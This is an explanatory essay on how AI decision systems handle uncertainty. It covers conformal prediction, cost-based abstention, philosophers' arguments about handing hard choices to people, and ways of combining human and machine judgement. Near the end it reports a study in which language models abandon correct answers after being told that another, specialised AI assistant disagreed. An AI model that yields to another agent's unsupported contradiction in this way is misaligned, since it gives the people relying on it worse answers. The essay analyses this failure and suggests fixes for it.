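Reusing each item weakens the coverage guarantee. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that the method guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage, which here is 80% instead of 90%, and proposes an alternative that restores the full guarantee. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) restores it by combining the repeated draws differently.

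Even the full guarantee is about what experts would say. If most dermatologists misread a certain kind of melanoma, the set will reliably contain their wrong diagnosis.

A set of answers can also mean either that at most one answer is correct or that several are defensible. If a program returns haemangioma and melanoma, the patient has at most one of them, and the doctor should order a test. If it returns two defensible treatments, a test may not be able to settle the choice, and the patient's preferences may matter more. Conformal prediction produces the same kind of list in both cases, so the system needs to show the doctor which case applies.

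### When abstaining is worth the cost

Abstaining makes sense when it costs less than the errors it is likely to prevent. If a correct answer costs nothing, the system should answer only when

chance of an error < cost of abstaining / cost of an error

Suppose that abstaining on an X-ray means paying a specialist £50 to read it, and that an error costs £1,000 on average. The system should answer only if its chance of being wrong is below 50/1,000, or 5%. Now suppose that it has a 2% chance of error on 800 of 1,000 X-rays and a 30% chance on the other 200. If the specialist is always right, the expected costs are:

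| Policy | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of specialist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 76 | £76,000 | £0 | £76,000 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | £0 | £50,000 | £50,000 |
| Abstain on the 200 hard X-rays | 16 | £16,000 | £10,000 | £26,000 |

Specialists also make mistakes. If this one is wrong about 10% of the hard X-rays, the last total rises to £46,000, still well below the cost of letting the system answer everything. If she is wrong about 30%, the hospital gains nothing from the £10,000 it spends.

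Ordinary accuracy scores discourage abstention. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns a tenth of a point on average, while an abstention earns nothing. To reflect how much worse an error is than an abstention in this example, a test would have to deduct 20 points for an error and 1 for an abstention.

Under the rule, a system should answer a pure judgement call, because yes and no are both defensible and neither is an error. A system that expects 40% of moderators to disagree with its answer doesn't have a 40% chance of being wrong. Any reason to pass such a case to a person must therefore be something other than accuracy, such as who is entitled to decide.

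### Chang's proposal to hand over hard choices

Ruth Chang's theory of parity holds that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), she criticizes AI systems for always ranking one option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She would add a fourth output, in which the system defers to a person.

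Chang argues in *Human in the Loop!* that when a machine is uncertain, can't compare its options or faces a vague concept, nothing about the options themselves rules out flipping a coin. But she thinks a coin flip is inappropriate when options are on a par, and concludes, in a line Wang quotes, that the machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

Recruitment is one of Chang's main examples. Suppose a school is choosing between a science teacher who knows the subject deeply and one who is excellent with struggling pupils. A system built on her plan would tell the hiring committee that this was a hard choice. The committee would discuss what the school most needed and pick one. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, the committee's decision would also change how the algorithm judged later candidates.

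Chang thinks a person has to do this because people can create reasons by committing themselves. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that someone who commits to being a philosopher gains a new reason to be one. She compares relying on AI for such choices to letting well-meaning parents plan your life, because they might choose a good career for you, but you would become the person they wanted.

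In *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, Kozlovski (2023) uses the same idea to decide what people should delegate. His test is whether there is an answer to find. He rejects high stakes as the test because we already let software trade stocks and drive cars. We are like detectives when there is an answer, and a machine may be better at finding it. But when there is none, we are like authors, and a machine that chose for us would be writing our story.

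This argument is persuasive for careers and marriages, where the person who chooses has to live with the result, but weaker for loans. A loan officer who commits to caution may be shaping the bank's character, but the applicant has no more say than if a machine had refused. Officers could also commit to different values and so treat identical applicants differently. Feeding each decision back into the system, as Chang suggests, would reduce that inconsistency within one bank.

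The proposal is also largely untested. Chang told Cherwell that the change would be expensive, and Oxford's Faculty of Law describes her project as a one-year effort using simplified "toy" models.

### Can a machine recognise a hard choice?

Wang, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, argues that AI agents built as *optimisers* can't identify hard choices. An optimiser searches for the option that scores best on its objectives, usually by giving each objective a weight and adding up the weighted scores.

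One of his examples is a choice between holidays in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's architecture. Suppose Lisbon scores 8 for price and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 5 and 8. The last column shows what happens if Lisbon becomes slightly cheaper and its price score rises to 8.1:

| Weight on price / architecture | Lisbon | Barcelona | Cheaper Lisbon |
|---|---|---|---|
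| 40% / 60% | 6.20 | 6.80 | 6.24 |
| 50% / 50% | 6.50 | 6.50 | 6.55 |
| 60% / 40% | 6.80 | 6.20 | 6.86 |

An agent that uses any single row will find either that one city is better or that they tie. If they tie, the small saving breaks the tie, so the cities were equal and not on a par. A person who finds the choice hard would say that neither city is better and that a small saving doesn't settle it, and no single row can produce that result.

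Another method, *Pareto optimisation*, removes only the options that are worse than another in some respect and better in none. It keeps both cities, but it also keeps both options in many easy choices. For an agent that cares about both saving lives and eating cake, a rescue and a slice of cake both remain, because each is better in one respect. Measuring how evenly a model spreads its probabilities doesn't help either, since a 50–50 split could come from ignorance or from two equal options.

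Wang suggests that an agent could contain several scoring systems with slightly different weights, and treat a choice as hard if they rank the options differently. Using all three rows of the table, it would treat the choice between the cities as hard, and the cheaper Lisbon wouldn't change that. He hasn't tested the idea, and somebody would have to choose the range of weights. Almost no choices would count as hard if the range were too narrow, and nearly all would if it were too wide. Because an optimiser could use several scores, his argument counts more against agents that use a single score than against optimisers in general.

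It also seems less damaging for language models, which can already say that a choice is hard and explain why. Wang replies that they are predicting text rather than weighing options of their own. That may be true, but a hospital that wants difficult cases flagged needs the model to flag the right ones, whatever it is doing internally. Wang's more practical objection is that training data rarely shows whether people found two options equal, incomparable or merely confusing. Developers could collect some of this data by improving one option slightly and asking people to choose again.

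Wang also doubts that human review is always the remedy. A car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous, and he thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading and some uses in healthcare and war. He notes that older software made choices for people for decades without identifying which ones were hard, and few objected. He would flip a coin to choose between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not to decide whether to fight in a war or stay with an elderly mother. He thinks human review makes most sense where choices are infrequent and slow.

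Wang also discusses the possibility of an agent that resolves a hard choice by revising its own objectives, as people sometimes do. He says that no known technology lets an agent do this the way people do, and that it could be dangerous because the new objectives might conflict with ours.

Adding a person may not fix an algorithm's weakness, even when there is time for review. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn policymakers against adding a human wherever an algorithm falls short, because a person and a machine working together behave differently from either alone. For example, a hiring committee that receives 200 "hard choices" a day will probably start approving whichever name comes first.

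### Should the person always prevail?

Debevoise & Plimpton argue in a 2022 article that a person should not automatically win a disagreement with a machine. They object that rules requiring human review often imply that the machine is wrong whenever the two differ. If a drunk driver and the car's software disagree about whether to brake, for example, nobody would want the driver to prevail.

Their main example is a dermatologist and a program that are equally accurate but make different mistakes. Suppose they check 1,000 moles, of which 50 are cancerous. Each is right about 90% of the cancers and 90% of the benign moles, and their errors are independent:

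| Who gets a biopsy | Cancers missed | Unnecessary biopsies | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone the dermatologist suspects | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Anyone either of them suspects | 0.5 | 180.5 | 181 |

The second policy makes many more errors, but most patients would prefer it because it misses a tenth as many cancers. In practice the gain would be smaller, because both misjudge some of the same moles.

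The law firm describes five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Examples | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| The machine ranks and a person selects | Job interviews, college admissions | The machine can find strong candidates but not choose among them; applicants expect a person to decide |
| The machine acts and a person can override it | Blocking a stolen credit card, emergency braking | Decisions are frequent and urgent; a person can quickly see and reverse a mistake |
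| The machine prevails | Blocking an infected email attachment, stopping a truck whose driver is asleep | Delay is dangerous; the person may be impaired; the machine's mistakes do less harm |
| Either can trigger the action | A mole biopsy, an extra security check | Both are accurate but make different errors; a miss is much worse than a false alarm |
| Each checks the other | Reading mammograms, finding privileged legal documents | Both kinds of error are costly; the machine is good at clearing routine cases; people are better at the rest, but not consistently |

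In the mammogram example, one radiologist reviews the scans that the machine classifies as normal with high confidence, and knows the machine's result. Another radiologist reads the rest without being told whether the machine flagged them as uncertain or as likely cancer. If she calls a scan normal when the machine had classified it as cancer with high confidence, she or a colleague has to look again. She still makes the final decision, but the second look can catch a cancer that a tired reader missed.

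Most of these examples have a correct answer, even if nobody knows it yet. The driver is asleep or awake, and the mole is cancerous or benign. The arrangements are harder to apply to the loan that a banker would refuse and an AI tool would grant, where the law firm says that neither is clearly right. Approving every applicant whom either of them accepts makes the bank's lending policy more generous more than it reduces errors, while requiring both to agree makes the policy stricter. The bank may have good reasons for either policy, but it should choose openly instead of treating the choice as a technical detail.

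Debevoise & Plimpton also suggest settling a disagreement by compromising or by bringing in a second person or a second machine. A compromise works for a loan amount but less well for an exam, where it could produce a middling mark that no examiner would defend.

### Models that handle doubt badly

A system can abstain or defer sensibly only if it responds well to doubt, and two studies from 2026 found that many models don't. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on multiple-choice medical questions. It replaced the correct answer with an option to abstain, leaving up to four wrong answers.

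The wording of that option made a large difference. On difficult real cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 abstained about half the time when the option was "None of the above", 25% of the time when it was "I don't know", and 20% of the time when it was "I need assistance". This is discouraging for anyone who wants a system to pass hard cases to a person.

The researchers then offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together. On average, the models chose "I don't know" between 5% and 9% of the time on the three sets of questions, and a wrong answer between 52% and 71% of the time. According to the paper's summary, merely including "I don't know" increased wrong answers, but the detailed results are mixed. Some models chose more wrong answers, others chose fewer, and only four of the 17 made the expected shift towards expressing uncertainty. When GPT-5.2 reasoned step by step, its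 wrong answers rose by 7% on one set of questions and fell by 6% on another.

Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been defensible. The question in the difficult cases is "What would you do next?", and the second-best option may still be reasonable once the best one is removed. Guo and colleagues didn't examine how close the remaining options were to the correct one. The models are also old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

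The other study avoids this problem because its questions had known answers. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, gave models 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage meant to determine the answer. They had dropped questions labelled "maybe" or "neutral". After a model answered, they told it that another AI assistant, specialised in the subject, had given the opposite answer without offering reasons.

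All five models in the main test became less accurate, by between 1.9 and 16.1 percentage points. On the medical questions, their combined accuracy fell from 87.3% to 79.3%. Four newer models did better in a smaller test with slightly different prompts, falling from 90.4% to 87.3% in medicine. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, lost no accuracy overall. Two of the older models lost accuracy mainly from being contradicted at all, rather than from the word "specialised".

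A specialist's disagreement is normally some evidence, so it can be reasonable to reconsider. The trouble is that a model with mostly correct answers has more to lose than to gain. If *a* is the share of its first answers that are correct, changing answers raises accuracy only if

rate of changing wrong answers / rate of changing correct answers > *a* / (1 − *a*)

If a model is right 90% of the time, changing its answers improves its accuracy only if it is more than nine times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one. Suppose it answers 100 questions, then fixes half of its ten wrong answers and spoils a tenth of its 90 correct ones. It is five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a correct one, but it gains five correct answers and loses nine, so its accuracy falls to 86%.

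The same arithmetic applies to a person who overrides a machine on yes-or-no questions. A reviewer who corrects half the errors of a 90% accurate system still lowers overall accuracy if she also reverses a tenth of its correct outputs.

Tang and Lin partly fixed the problem by telling models to change an answer only if the passage supported the change. For three models, this cut the number of correct answers they abandoned from 171 to 76. It helped less when the other assistant gave an argument for its answer.

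### Treating a settled question as open

The models in Tang and Lin's study treated settled questions as open, which is also a mistake and sometimes a dangerous one. If a patient asks whether antibiotics cure a cold, "doctors take different views" is a worse answer than "no", even if some doctors prescribe them. Similarly, a car that asks its driver whether the moon is a traffic light has made a mistake, even if it doesn't brake.

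Rewarding systems for recognising disagreement could make this mistake more common. Suppose a test contains 30 questions on which experts reasonably differ, and a system answers all of them with "there are several defensible views". It gets full marks, but so would a program that gave that reply to everything. Adding 70 settled questions would expose the program, which would get all 70 wrong. The settled questions should include some on which people loudly disagree for bad reasons, because a system that has only learned to detect disagreement would fail those.

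When a case involves both a question with a clear answer and a judgement call, the system should separate them. If a lender's system has misread the income of an applicant with a short credit history, it should correct the income from the payslip and ask a loan officer only about the credit history.
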